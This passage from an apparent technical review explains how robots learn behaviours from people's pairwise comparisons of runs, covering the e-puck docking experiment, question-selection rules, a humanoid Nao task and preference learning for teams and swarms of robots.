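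In the first test, a script used a hidden weight vector to compare points from a fixed set of 1,000, each described by 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, with no robot or policy involved. Over 101 repetitions, the approximation performed similarly to a direct estimate of the criterion from 10,000 sampled weight vectors.

Two simulated control tasks followed, again with scripted judges. In the mountain car problem, the policy was a neural network with 37 weights, and the script picked the run that reached the top soonest or got closest to it. In the other task, a network with 397 weights set the drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over 12 months, and the script picked the run with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. Because chance affected the patient's progress, the method averaged each candidate policy's score over 11 runs.

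APRIL needed about 15 comparisons on each task to match inverse reinforcement learning, which took 7 iterations on the mountain car and 2 on the cancer task. But inverse reinforcement learning started with an expert demonstration, while APRIL received only one bit of feedback per run. CMA-ES, a general-purpose search algorithm, did not catch up on either task in the rounds tested. About 15 comparisons can therefore be enough for small tasks with an error-free judge. It is unclear how much the selection rule contributed to this result, because Akrour and colleagues did not run APRIL with a simpler rule on these tasks.

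### One new run per question

In the table above, X and Y have the highest expected utility of selection, but showing them takes two new runs. Comparing a new run with the best run so far takes only one, which halves the time the robot spends performing and the person spends watching. The search is also easier, because the robot looks for one policy instead of two.

The drawback is that the best pair may not include the best run so far. In the example, the expected utility of selection falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The person's answer is just as useful there, since both pairs have an expected posterior utility of 0.75, but in other cases it may be less useful. Akrour and colleagues support the shortcut with a guarantee that holds if the person makes no mistakes. If the robot takes the run with the highest expected utility and adds the best partner for it, the pair achieves at least 75% of the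 highest possible expected posterior utility. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the best run so far, which may not have the highest expected utility (in the example, X does). But it has won its comparisons, so its expected utility is usually high.

The shortcut also relies on the person remembering the best run so far, which may be several runs back. If they misremember it, the robot will still interpret their answer as a judgment of the actual run. If they mistakenly answer "better", a worse run also becomes the standard for later questions.

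### Searching for a policy to show

Even the e-puck had far too many possible policies to score one by one. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot maximise the expected utility of selection directly either, because it adds up a reward for each state, whereas the criterion depends on whether the whole run beats the best run so far. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour and colleagues turned the problem into a series of ordinary ones:

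1. Draw a random utility from the current estimate, with more probable utilities more likely to come up.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for that utility, and calculate the policy's average behaviour description.
3. Take all the utilities under which this policy beats the best run so far, and average them in proportion to their probabilities.
4. Go back to step 2 with the averaged utility, and stop when the policy no longer improves.

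If the person makes no mistakes, the score never falls from one round to the next. The new policy is at least as good on average under the utilities from step 3, and under all other utilities the person can still choose the best run so far.

But the search can get stuck. In the example, if it starts from the utility that favours fast runs, it finds Y. Only that utility ranks Y above the best run so far, so the search ends there with a score of 0.7. If it starts from the utility that favours gentle runs, it finds X. Both utilities rank X above the best run so far, and X is also the best choice for their average, so the search ends there with a score of 0.6. The e-puck's program therefore started from 50 random utilities and kept the best result. It could do this without moving the robot because it had a table of how the robot's actions change its state.

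The person judges a run of the policy that the search produces. Noise in a physical robot's sensors and motors can make each run of the same policy different, so the robot may find a run that would be excellent to ask the person about and then be unable to repeat it.

One solution is to average the score over several runs of each policy, as APRIL did for the simulated patient. Scoring the policy's average behaviour description instead takes less computation, but it undervalues policies with variable results. For example, if a policy's runs are worth 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half, its average run is worth 0.5. If the best run so far is also worth 0.5, the policy seems to offer no improvement. But the person picks the better of the new run and the best so far, which gives an expected worth of (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. The robot could also record runs on its own and show the person the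 most informative recording. The person would then see exactly the run that the robot selected, but the robot would have to perform many runs that nobody watches.

### Information gain and easy questions

Other researchers choose questions to learn the utility itself as quickly as possible. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used volume removal, which looks for the pair of behaviours whose comparison should rule out the most candidate utilities. In a simulated driving task, it learned faster than methods that did not select their questions.

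*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identified a flaw in volume removal, which maximises the expected value of 1 − P(answer | w), where w is the person's true set of weights. If the two runs are identical, each answer has a probability of 1/2 whatever the weights are, so the expression equals 1/2, its highest possible value. A perfectly clear question that splits the candidates in half also scores 1/2. The rule had worked in practice because the search usually stopped at some other pair before it reached an identical one, but it still tended to produce pairs that people could barely tell apart. For example, to find out how fast someone wants a robot to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, it might offer 4.9 and 5.1.

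Bıyık and colleagues maximised information gain instead:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when answering. Comparing identical runs gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, while a clear question that splits the candidates in half gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In the earlier example with the e-puck's noise, comparing X with the best run so far gains 0 bits, because the person picks X with probability 0.76 whichever runs they prefer. Comparing Y with that same run gains 0.91 bit.

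The researchers tested both rules on people, who each answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. Fifteen people judged simulated runs of a car and a robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve judged a physical Fetch robot reaching among obstacles. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. They also preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain in both simulated tasks. The researchers did not compare final behaviours on the Fetch because computing them would have taken too long, so the physical part of the study shows that the questions were easier, but not that the robot learned better. These runs were planned sequences of actions, so no policy needed training.

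The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If the burden of each question is expressed in bits, the robot stops once no question's expected information gain exceeds its burden.

But information gain can also be high when nobody would choose either run. Suppose one run is worth 0.4 to someone who likes fast runs and 0 to someone who likes gentle ones, and another is worth 0 to the first person and 0.4 to the second. Comparing them also gains 0.91 bit. The expected utility of selection is only 0.4 for this pair, against 0.7 for Y and the best run so far, because the person has to choose between two poor runs. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library of selection rules, also distinguishes learning the whole utility from finding the best run. It reports that rules based on regret or Thompson sampling need fewer answers to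 find the best run.

### Choosing several questions at once

Selecting a question can take a lot of computation, and the person has to wait for it. A robot can shorten the wait by choosing questions in batches. Bıyık and colleagues warn in *APReL* that taking the top-scoring questions produces near-duplicates, so answering one makes most of the others redundant. One method in the APReL library starts with a larger set of high-scoring questions, then repeatedly finds the two most similar and drops the less informative one until the batch is small enough. Another uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that gives higher probability to sets of questions that are both informative and varied.

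Batches save computing time but require more answers, because the robot cannot use one answer to choose the next question in the batch. They make sense when selecting a question takes longer than showing the runs. For the e-puck, showing runs took up almost all of the session, so batches would have saved little time.

### How many answers selection saves

Bıyık says that information gain made learning ten times as data-efficient as earlier rules such as volume removal, but this doesn't mean it needs a tenth as many answers as random questions would. In 2019 simulations with 100 scripted users, Bıyık and colleagues found that learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks. But the users made only slightly fewer mistakes on the questions chosen by information gain than on random ones, so those questions were easy mainly in comparison with volume removal's.

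All these rules optimise only the next question, since finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable. For information gain, Bıyık and colleagues proved that choosing questions this way gathers at least 95% of the information that the best possible sequence would, if the robot asks about three times as many questions. This is a worst-case guarantee, not a measure of how much better the method is than asking at random.

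The physical experiments don't provide that figure either, because the e-puck experiment used only one selection rule and the Fetch study measured how easy the questions were, not how many the robot needed.

In *APRIL*'s artificial test, random selection caught up with careful selection as the descriptions grew from 10 numbers to 100. Part of the reason is computational. Akrour and colleagues note that the support vector machine's solution approximates the average utility less well in higher dimensions, and that the direct estimate used the same 10,000 samples throughout. More computation might restore some of the advantage. But with 100 unknown weights and a few dozen answers, even a random question usually concerns combinations of weights that earlier answers barely covered, so its answer is still hard to predict and almost as informative as the answer to a carefully chosen question. The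 e-puck's sixteen states are near the low end of the tested range, where careful selection helped most, while the histograms in the 2011 robot experiments had up to almost 1,000 numbers, far above the range.

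## The docking experiment on a physical robot

### What docking involves

To dock, a robot has to find its partner, line up with it, make contact and latch on. Symbrion planned two types of robot that moved differently but had compatible docking units. In *On distributed autonomous morphogenesis in a self-assembly robotic system*, Liu and Winfield pictured them joined in the shape of a snake or a scorpion. According to *Self-assembly in heterogeneous modular robots*, the robots would first connect flat on the ground, and the assembled organism would then lift itself and move as one body. The connections therefore had to carry weight. In one early strategy, only one robot could join at a time, and only with its front face, so a robot that reached the right spot at the wrong angle could not dock.

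Symbrion's engineers guided the approach with infrared light. Winfield (2012), a member of the project, describes docking faces with infrared transmitters and receivers, and an assembly algorithm that starts from a "seed" robot. His colleague Wenguo Liu demonstrated the algorithm on three physical robots. Liu and Winfield also had simulated robots assemble into a variety of flat shapes using only infrared sensing and communication.

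PolyBot, an older robot made of hinged modules, also has infrared emitters and detectors in its connection plates. To latch, an actuator turns a catch into grooves on the other module's pins. The actuator is made of shape-memory alloy, a metal that changes shape when heated. One early robot with a forklift mechanism used a camera to dock with a teammate from up to 30 centimetres away and up to 30 degrees out of alignment, though a separate PC had to process the images.

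Symbrion's engineers designed their approach behaviours by hand. The e-puck experiment tested whether a robot could instead learn to approach another robot from a person's judgments. *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2013) describes the task as reaching another robot for docking, but the e-puck only had to drive up to the other robot and stop.

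### From camera image to action

The e-puck's camera took four images a second. In each image, the program looked for the pixels lit by the stationary robot's lights. It estimated the distance from the largest vertical coordinate among these pixels and sorted the result into five bands. It estimated the direction from the midpoint between the leftmost and rightmost lit pixels and sorted that into three bands. For example, if the lights covered columns 10 to 20 of the image's 52 columns, the midpoint would be column 15, which falls in the left band if the bands are equally wide.

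The e-puck drove forward or backward for three time steps per decision, but turned or stayed put for one. A run of 80 time steps therefore contained between 27 and 80 decisions. If a time step corresponded to one camera image, a run lasted 20 seconds.

The judge wanted the robot to come close enough to its partner and stop, according to a poster about the experiment by Akrour and colleagues. After answering, the judge carried the robot back to the start. The lights were already in view from there, so the robot never had to search for its partner.

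The robot's description of a run did not quite match what the judge wanted. With the discount factor of 0.95, the first 20 of the 80 steps make up 65% of the description. If the robot reaches the goal state after 20 steps and stays there, the goal state makes up the other 35%. If it drives away again after step 60, that share only drops to 32%, although the judge would see a robot that had failed to stop. The description separates early arrivals from late ones much better, since the share is 11% for a robot that arrives after 40 steps and stays.

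### Five sessions and a wrong answer

Akrour and colleagues ran the experiment five times from scratch and measured how often the learned policy visited the goal state. After five answers, all five policies reached it. They compare this with the 10 to 15 answers that APRIL needed on tasks such as the simulated mountain car, and they call the docking task easy. The robot could get from start to goal by routes that kept the lights in view the whole way, so it could improve steadily without losing sight of its partner.

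In one session, the judge's third answer mistakenly favoured a run that had spent much less time in the goal state, and the estimated value of having nothing in sight rose above that of every other state. Under that estimate, the robot's best policy is to lose sight of its partner. The estimate had recovered one round later.

The noise model is part of the explanation, because it had kept the judge's true utility among the candidates. The next question was probably easy, too. A policy that seeks to have nothing in sight is obviously wrong to anyone watching, so the judge was unlikely to make a second mistake right away. A subtler error might have lasted longer, because the runs that followed would have looked more reasonable.

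The averaged results also dip at the sixth answer, which Akrour and colleagues attribute to a judge's error in one of the sessions. An error at the third answer seems unlikely to have caused this dip if the robot had recovered one round later. The judge may have made another mistake, but the researchers mention only one.

### Two papers about one experiment

*On-board Robot Interactive Training* calls the learning algorithm MAY, and *Interactive Robot Education* calls it Interactive Bayesian Policy Search (IBPS). Both papers came out of the same work in 2013. They describe the same robot, states and actions, and report five sessions with the same outcome, including the mistaken third answer. They should count as one experiment, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

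The papers differ on what the judge could answer. With IBPS, the judge chose between "better" and "worse". With MAY, the judge could also activate the e-puck's side sensors to say that the new run was neither better nor worse than the best run so far. Akrour and colleagues added this option because two runs could be equally unsuitable. They do not report how often anyone used it.

MAY treats "neither" as two opposite answers, one in favour of each run. Suppose the noise limit M is 0.5. If the two runs are equally good under a candidate utility, each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the pair has a probability of 0.25. If the runs differ by 0.3, the pair's probability is about 0.045 (0.953 × 0.047), and if they differ by 0.5 or more, it is zero. A single "neither" therefore permanently rules out every utility under which the runs differ by M or more.

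This could cause trouble early in a session, when both runs may end far from the goal but one may keep the lights in view for longer. A judge who answers "neither" because both failed is telling the robot that keeping the lights in view makes little difference, which is the opposite of what it needs to learn.

### What the e-puck did not have to do

The researchers acted as the judges, and they made a mistake even though they knew which state was the goal and how the robot would interpret their answers. The experiment did not test how well an outsider would do.

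Akrour and colleagues also supplied the robot's transition model, a table of how its actions change its state, for 80 combinations of state and action. They do not explain how they obtained it. Without this table, a robot would have to drive around to build one, or try out many policies that nobody judges.

The table can only be approximate, because the sixteen states leave out things that affect what happens next. If the lights disappear to the left, turning left brings them back soon, while turning right takes most of a full circle. But the robot is in the same "nothing in sight" state whichever side the lights disappeared on, and its policy has just one action for that state.

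Real docking also requires much more precise alignment. With three equal direction bands, each would be about 17 pixels wide, a third of the camera's view. The states don't include which way the partner is facing, so an e-puck would get the same credit for arriving at the partner's side as for arriving in front of a docking face. Only one robot moved, and the two did not latch together. Akrour and colleagues planned to try harder target states later.

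An engineer could easily have programmed the robot to turn towards the lights, drive forward, and stop when close. A reward function would also have been easy to write, since the researchers measured success by visits to the goal state. The experiment is best understood as a test of the learning loop on hardware, not as evidence that comparisons are a better way to program docking. It shows that a robot with noisy sensors and a fallible judge can go from random behaviour to reaching a simple goal in about five answers, provided that the effects of its actions are already known.

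The docking experiment also doesn't show how much the careful choice of runs contributed. Sebag and colleagues later tested this on the simulated cancer treatment, where APRIL did significantly better than the same method without active selection. That result came from a script's judgments of simulated patients, so it may not carry over to a physical robot with so few states.

### Grid worlds and the cost of distrust

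Each of the two papers also reports a simulated experiment on a 25-cell grid, with a script as the judge. The robot could move in four directions or stay put, and half of its attempted moves failed at random. A run lasted 300 time steps.

In the MAY study, the script preferred the run that reached the goal cell sooner or, if neither reached it, the one that got closer. After 60 answers, only 75% of the 41 repetitions had produced a policy that reached the goal, a much weaker result than the e-puck's.

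Akrour and colleagues suspect two causes. One is that the program never replaced the random weight vectors it drew at the start. After many answers, a few vectors hold nearly all of the probability, so the program has little left to choose among. This gets worse with more states. The IBPS version drew new vectors whenever the effective number of vectors fell below a fifth of the original number.

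The script's preferences may also have been at fault. During the first 15 rounds, the robot mostly stayed near the start. By round 30, it was spending more time near the goal, but after that it began to wander over the whole grid again. The script judged runs only by when the robot reached the goal, so it rated a run that touched the goal and left as highly as one that arrived at the same moment and stayed. Akrour and colleagues conclude that a judge has to distinguish good runs from very good ones, as well as bad ones from very bad ones. They offer this explanation tentatively, and the study does not separate the effect of the script's preferences from that of the problem with the weight vectors.

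The IBPS study used a different script, which evaluated runs using a hidden utility. The goal cell had a utility of 1, and utility fell with distance from the goal, to 1/256 or less, so the robot received credit for staying near the goal. The script's evaluations also included random mistakes, which were more frequent when the robot's expected error rate was too high, as described earlier.

*Learning with the human in the loop* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2015) explains this as a loop in which a distrustful robot keeps showing similar runs and the resulting mistakes slow it down further.

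The noise formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two candidate utilities are equally likely, and run A is better than run B by 0.15 under the first and worse by 0.15 under the second. If the judge prefers A, a robot that assumes a noise limit of 0.25 now considers the first utility about 20 times as likely as the second, while one that assumes a limit of 1 considers it only 2.5 times as likely. With a limit of 1, three such answers raise the ratio to only 16 to 1.

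The judge makes more errors when the robot shows two similar runs. A judge whose true limit is 0.25 picks the wrong run about 5% of the time when the two differ by 0.15, but 24% of the time when they differ by 0.05. A robot that learns slowly and keeps showing close pairs can therefore cause an otherwise reliable judge to make frequent errors.

This effect can outweigh the judge's ability in the short run. Sebag and colleagues report that the robot at first did better with a less reliable judge whom it trusted than with a more reliable one whom it distrusted, though over a whole session it did better with the more reliable judge. The short-run result matters because a person may give up after a dozen questions.

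The judge was a script, so these results leave out any psychological effects, as Sebag and colleagues acknowledge. Akrour and colleagues think people who see little progress may become discouraged and answer less consistently, which would strengthen the loop. The grid experiments could not test this. A real person might instead notice that the runs are getting too similar and watch more closely.

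Similar runs remain a problem for newer methods. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) reports that existing methods perform substantially worse when judges make errors on similar runs. Its method maintains a varied population of policies, partly so that it can show people behaviours they can clearly tell apart.

### Teaching a humanoid to raise its hand

A year after the e-puck papers, *Programming by Feedback* applied the same approach to Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. The robot had to reach a target state, such as having its hand raised. Each run began in the same state and lasted ten actions, with three actions to choose from. Akrour and colleagues tested versions of the task with 13 and 20 states and averaged the results over five sessions.

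The e-puck started with a complete table of what its actions do, but the program had to estimate the Nao's table from 1,000 random transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Each combination of state and action was observed about 26 times on average in the smaller version and 17 times in the larger one. Akrour and colleagues list the Nao among the tasks without a simulator, so the transitions presumably came from the robot itself.

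| | e-puck | Nao, 13 states | Nao, 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Length of a run | 80 time steps | 10 actions | 10 actions |
| Transition model | Supplied | Estimated from 1,000 transitions | Estimated from 1,000 transitions |
| Comparisons needed | 5 | 10 | 24 |
| Sessions | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Judges | The researchers | Not stated | Not stated |

The 13-state and 20-state tasks needed more comparisons than the e-puck task, even though they allow far fewer policies (about 1.6 million and 3.5 billion, compared with 153 billion). The distance to the target is a more likely explanation than the number of policies. In the 13-state version, the quickest successful run takes five actions, which leaves five to spare. In the 20-state version it takes all ten, so a single wasted action means failure. The person therefore has few successes to reward and must mostly compare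 failures. The larger version also has more weights to estimate, so one cannot tell from the experiment how much each factor contributed.

The figures are slightly uncertain, because Sebag and colleagues give 12 and 25 comparisons in their 2015 talk instead of 10 and 24. These are averages over only five sessions, so a difference this small does not change the conclusion.

The number of comparisons also understates how much the robot had to move. A thousand transitions take as much movement as 100 runs, and a person judged only 10 or 24 runs. Nobody has to watch the robot closely while it collects the transitions, and the same table can be reused for other target states. Random arm movements are fairly harmless on a small humanoid, but a robot that can fall or hit something could not collect data this way so easily.

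Akrour and colleagues conclude that a person can teach simple behaviours in minutes. The computation took about ten minutes per session, compared with less than one for each of the simulated tasks in the paper. Even after adding the time the robot spent moving, the claim seems reasonable for behaviours this simple.

In their account of the experiment, Akrour and colleagues say that the Nao was trained on the robot itself, but they don't say who judged its runs. On a poster for the same paper, they remark that all the experts, including themselves, made mistakes, which suggests that people gave at least some of the feedback in their studies. However, they don't connect this remark to the Nao, and they plot its progress as "true utility", a score that a script could also have used to judge the runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can control a physical humanoid with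 a transition model estimated from data, but weak evidence about how well people can teach one.

Akrour and colleagues hoped to move on to a task with continuous states and actions, in which the Nao would grasp a soft plastic glass. The robot had no touch sensors, so it would have had to rely on its camera and the person's judgments instead. The group expected the task to be difficult for the person too, who would have to judge the grip by sight.

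## Teams and swarms of robots

When a robot learns alone, a better run usually means that its policy has improved. But a person judging a team gives feedback on what the robots achieved together, so the learning program has to work out which of them were responsible for the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose three robots explore a floor divided into tiles, and a person prefers whichever run covers more of it. In the first run, robots A, B and C cover 10 tiles each. All three then change their policies, and in the second run they cover 18, 8 and 7. The person correctly prefers the second run (33 tiles against 30), but B and C covered fewer tiles than before. If the program reinforces whatever each robot did in the better run, it reinforces worse behavior in B and C. Even a tile count for each robot may not show which policies improved, because A may have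 covered tiles that B would otherwise have reached.

The answer still gives some information about each robot. Suppose each of the three robots is equally likely to have improved or got worse, always by the same amount. The team is better in four of the eight possible combinations, and A improved in three of those four. An answer that the team is better therefore raises the probability that A improved from 50% to 75%, a gain of 0.19 bit. In a swarm of 25 robots, the same answer raises the probability only to 58%, a gain of about 0.02 bit.

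The program could change one robot's policy at a time, so that each human answer is about that change alone. But a round of changes then takes as many comparisons as there are robots, and each answer holds only for the teammates' current policies. If robot A learns to go left because robot B goes right, going left may be useless once B's policy changes.

Local sensing adds another difficulty because the person sees the whole team from outside, while each robot has to act on its own sensor readings. During training, a program can use every robot's position to estimate the person's utility, but the finished policies have to work without that information.

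Giving all the robots the same policy, as in the simulated two-robot exploration task of 2011, makes the problem easier. The program can then compare whole policies without having to determine which robot's policy to keep. But if it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the shared policy action by action, it still has to determine which robot's actions helped.

### Comparing robots instead of runs

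A person can also supply the missing information by comparing the robots with each other. An early version of this idea used an operator's choices of which robot to help. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, considered one person supervising a fleet of imperfect robots and taking over one at a time. With many robots, the operator can no longer keep track of which one needs help most. The researchers therefore recorded the operator's choices with a small fleet and trained a neural network to predict them in a larger one. They assumed that the operator picks robot i with probability

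$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\varphi(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\varphi(s_j)}}$$

where φ(s) is the value the operator sees in taking over a robot in state s. With two robots, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The model treats the operator's choice as relative, which matters when two robots are stuck and the operator can help only one. A simpler model that sorts robots into "helped" and "not helped" will treat the other robot as fine. In a simulation with twelve robots and a scripted operator, the relative model matched the operator's true first choice 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler model.

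For the hardware demonstration, one of the paper's authors drove small JetBot robots in laps around buckets. The network learned from 1,300 examples of the author choosing which of two robots to control. The method records a choice at every time step, so these examples probably represent far fewer than 1,300 separate decisions. The author then supervised three robots, and the team performed better when the network switched control to a new robot every five seconds than when the author chose. The evidence is thin because it comes from one expert user and five one-minute trials. A study with twelve participants also found an improvement, but its robots were simulated.

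Swamy and colleagues avoided the credit assignment problem because their robots did not cooperate. Their model scores each robot independently. In a team that carries an object together, however, whether one robot needs help depends on what the others are doing.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, applied comparisons between robots to a cooperative task. Five unmanned boats defend an island against five faster ones. After each run, the evaluator marks every defending boat as good or poor, and the program treats each pair of a good and a poor boat as a comparison. It trains a reward model by minimising

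$$-\sum_{i \in \text{good}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{poor}} \ln P(i \succ j)$$

where P(i ≻ j) is the Bradley-Terry probability, with the boats' predicted rewards as utilities. If three boats are good and two are poor, one run yields six comparisons. But if all five are poor, it yields none, so a run in which every boat misbehaves teaches the model nothing.

The researchers sort feedback into three types. Within-agent feedback concerns a boat's own conduct, between-agent feedback concerns how boats affect each other, and whole-team feedback concerns the division of work. The types help evaluators organise their observations but do not change the learning algorithm. The researchers tested one rule of each type, comparing marks for individual boats with a single judgment of the team:

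| Type of feedback | Rule | Accuracy of reward model, team judged | Accuracy of reward model, boats marked | Rule satisfied before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-agent | Stay inside a circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7%, 72.4% |
| Between-agent | Avoid risky crossings of paths | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6%, 45.0% |
| Whole-team | One defender for each attacker | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6%, 59.9% |

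Marking individual boats helped most with the two rules that involve more than one boat. The policies improved modestly, while the share of successful defences stayed near its original 85% or rose slightly. The researchers had to balance the original and learned rewards carefully, because the boats stopped defending the island altogether when the learned reward had too much weight.

All of these runs were simulated, and no people judged them. A script written by ChatGPT applied the rules to the simulation logs, and the same script later measured whether the boats had improved. Each reward model used 10,000 runs of up to 300 seconds, which would take a person up to 833 hours to watch at normal speed. Marking boats also requires the evaluator to solve the credit assignment problem. This works if a boat has visibly left its circle, but when two paths cross, the evaluator has to decide which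 boat was at fault.

### Sorting and filtering swarm behaviours

With a large swarm, the person may not know what the robots can do, and so may not know what to ask for. Connor Mattson, a doctoral researcher at the University of Utah, has used human judgments to explore what swarms can do. *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* (Mattson, 2026) summarises this work and his research on teaching robot teams.

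*Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (Mattson and Brown, 2023) simulates 24 very simple robots. In the basic version, each has one sensor that detects whether another robot is straight ahead. The policy consists of two wheel speeds for when the sensor detects a robot and two for when it does not. All 24 robots share this policy, so the search does not have to divide credit among them. Even so, the swarm may clump together, spread out or circle like a wheel, and it is hard to predict which from the four speeds.

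A person looked at images of the robots' paths and sorted them into classes, adding a new class when none fitted. The researchers used the classes to train a neural network that turns each image into five numbers. For an image a, another image p from the same class and an image n from a different class, the network minimises

$$\max\{0,\; \lVert a-p\rVert - \lVert a-n\rVert + m\}$$

where the letters stand for the images' five-number descriptions. The loss reaches zero once n is farther from a than p is by at least the margin m. Sorting is an efficient way to collect such triplets. Ten images in two classes of five give 200 of them, because each class has 20 ordered pairs and each pair can go with any of the five images in the other class.

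The five numbers are a behaviour description, like the histograms in the 2011 work, except that they reflect which behaviours a person sees as similar. Novelty Search then looks for policies whose descriptions are far from those of the policies it has already found. The person never says which behaviour is better, so the program learns how to tell behaviours apart but not which one to aim for.

The human labels made a small difference. On test triplets, descriptions designed by experts put the image from the same class closer 84.7% of the time. The network did so 86.5% of the time without human labels and 88.1% with them, though some of that gain may come from a filter for dull policies that the researchers added at the same time. The search found an average of 6.0 distinct behaviours with the network and 5.8 with the expert descriptions. When the robots had two sensors, it found 6.1 with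 the network and 5.1 with the expert descriptions.

People had a larger effect when they took part in the search itself. In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) simulated swarms in which some robots followed one policy and the rest another. Their program periodically showed a person the most novel behaviours found so far. The automated search instead grouped all the results at the end, which tended to lose rare behaviours. The version with a person outperformed the automated search by 91% and random search by 39%. The study found 23 behaviours, including one in which one group of robots tries to surround another that is escaping. However, a human overseer also decided which behaviours were interesting and distinct enough to count, so the results depend partly on that person's taste.

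### From simulated swarms to physical ones

The 2023 simulations ignored friction, and robots that collided slid past each other. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) tested which simulated behaviors carry over to real robots, using eight wheeled robots that cost about $80 each. They first measured the real robots, then added friction to the simulator and lowered its speed limit so that the sensors would work reliably. They also changed the robots, for example by adding shields so that collisions would not jam the wheels.

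The search in this simulator produced 30 policies with a recognisable group behaviour. Twenty worked on the physical robots at the first attempt and 27 within three attempts, with no change to the policy. Without the improvements to the simulator, only 4 of 18 worked at the first attempt and 5 within three. Wall following and milling, in which the robots revolve around the group's centre without forming a neat circle, never worked on hardware. Both are among the six behaviours that Mattson and Brown had counted in simulation. A person who picks a favourite from simulated runs may therefore choose a behaviour the real swarm cannot perform.

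This study shows that swarm policies can transfer to physical robots, but not that human feedback produced those policies. The researchers compared expert-designed descriptions with ones a network learned from unlabelled videos. People only identified the resulting behaviours and checked whether the robots reproduced them.

### One reward for different bodies

Teams may also contain robots with different bodies, and collecting separate comparisons for each body would take a lot of work. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested whether a reward model can carry over to a new body. Mattson calls the project X-Prefs in a summary. A simulated robot had to push three blocks into a zone using a short, medium or long stick or a gripper. The reward model learned from videos of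 robots with the short stick, long stick and gripper, and a robot with the medium stick then trained on the predicted reward.

The new robot learned to push blocks into the zone, but it tried to move as many as possible in one push and had little incentive to continue once two were in. A program computed the model's 5,000 comparisons from the true reward. The study used no human judges, physical robots or teams, so its relevance to mixed teams has not been shown.

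One of its results is relevant to the boat study. A network trained to recognise the finished task ranked 76% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71% for a method based on sorting runs into quality grades, but the second method's reward produced much better policies. Kim and colleagues compared team judgments with marks for individual boats only by the accuracy of the reward models, and they did not train policies on the team judgments. Their results therefore do not show how much the individual marks would improve the boats' behaviour.

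### Demonstrating to a team

In *R2BC*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) found a way for a person to play the part of one robot in a small team. Akrour and colleagues had doubted that a person could do this among many robots. A person cannot steer several robots well at once, because there are too many controls and too much to watch, so the person steers one robot for a whole run while the others follow their current policies, then moves on to the next. Each robot learns to copy the actions the person showed it.

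In simulated tasks with two or three robots and a scripted demonstrator, this method worked at least as well as learning from near-perfect demonstrations for all the robots at once. The researchers suggest that near-perfect demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a teammate's mistake, whereas half-trained teammates make plenty of mistakes for the demonstrator to correct. Teams of physical robots trained from a real person's demonstrations scored 3.25 times as high as conventional centralised copying on a navigation task and 5.9 times as high on a block-pushing task.

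The effort of collecting demonstrations grows with the size of the team. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that each robot needs 30 to 50 demonstrations and that the demonstrator's own skill limits the result. At that rate, three robots would need 90 to 150 demonstrations, and a swarm of 24 with separate policies would need 720 to 1,200.

Group commands avoid this growth. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) built a simulator in which a person selects robots and tells them to stop, wander, come to a point, leave it or spread out. Each demonstration lasted 51 seconds. A network learned to distinguish demonstrated behaviour from the policy's behaviour using 23 numbers that describe the whole swarm, and the policy received reward when the network classified its behaviour as demonstrated. The policy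 used only one robot's readings, so every robot could run a copy.

The robots could not always copy what the person showed them. When the person gathered them quickly and left them standing together, the policy learned mainly to stand still. When the person spread them across the arena, the robots learned to move apart only until they lost sight of each other, because their sensors had a range of two metres. In a foraging task, the person easily guided them back and forth between two zones, but the trained robots wandered at random and reached the zones by accident.

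Demonstrations and training took place in simulation. Kraus and Kuckling then ran the policies for five of the six tasks on three physical TurtleBots. They left out foraging, partly because the robots could not sense the floor's colour. The behaviours remained recognisable, except that one policy meant to spread the robots out gathered them instead. Collision protection, which the simulator lacked, made the robots stop farther apart when they gathered.

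A person can demonstrate a task to a swarm if they know how to produce the desired result and have a manageable way to control the robots, and if the robots can sense enough to reproduce that result.

No team of physical robots in these studies learned online from a person's comparisons of its runs. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, but Mattson had not run one by the time of his 2026 summary. He listed teaching teams through a mixture of preferences, corrections and demonstrations as planned work.

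## Tuning exoskeletons and legged robots by comparison

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears, so the person judging it feels every movement. Atalante, developed by Wandercraft, has twelve motorised joints and lets someone with paralysed legs walk without crutches. Its sensors record forces under the feet but don't measure comfort. Researchers often tune exoskeletons to reduce the energy the wearer uses, but this makes little sense for Atalante because the machine does the walking. The wearer can still tell whether one gait felt better than another.

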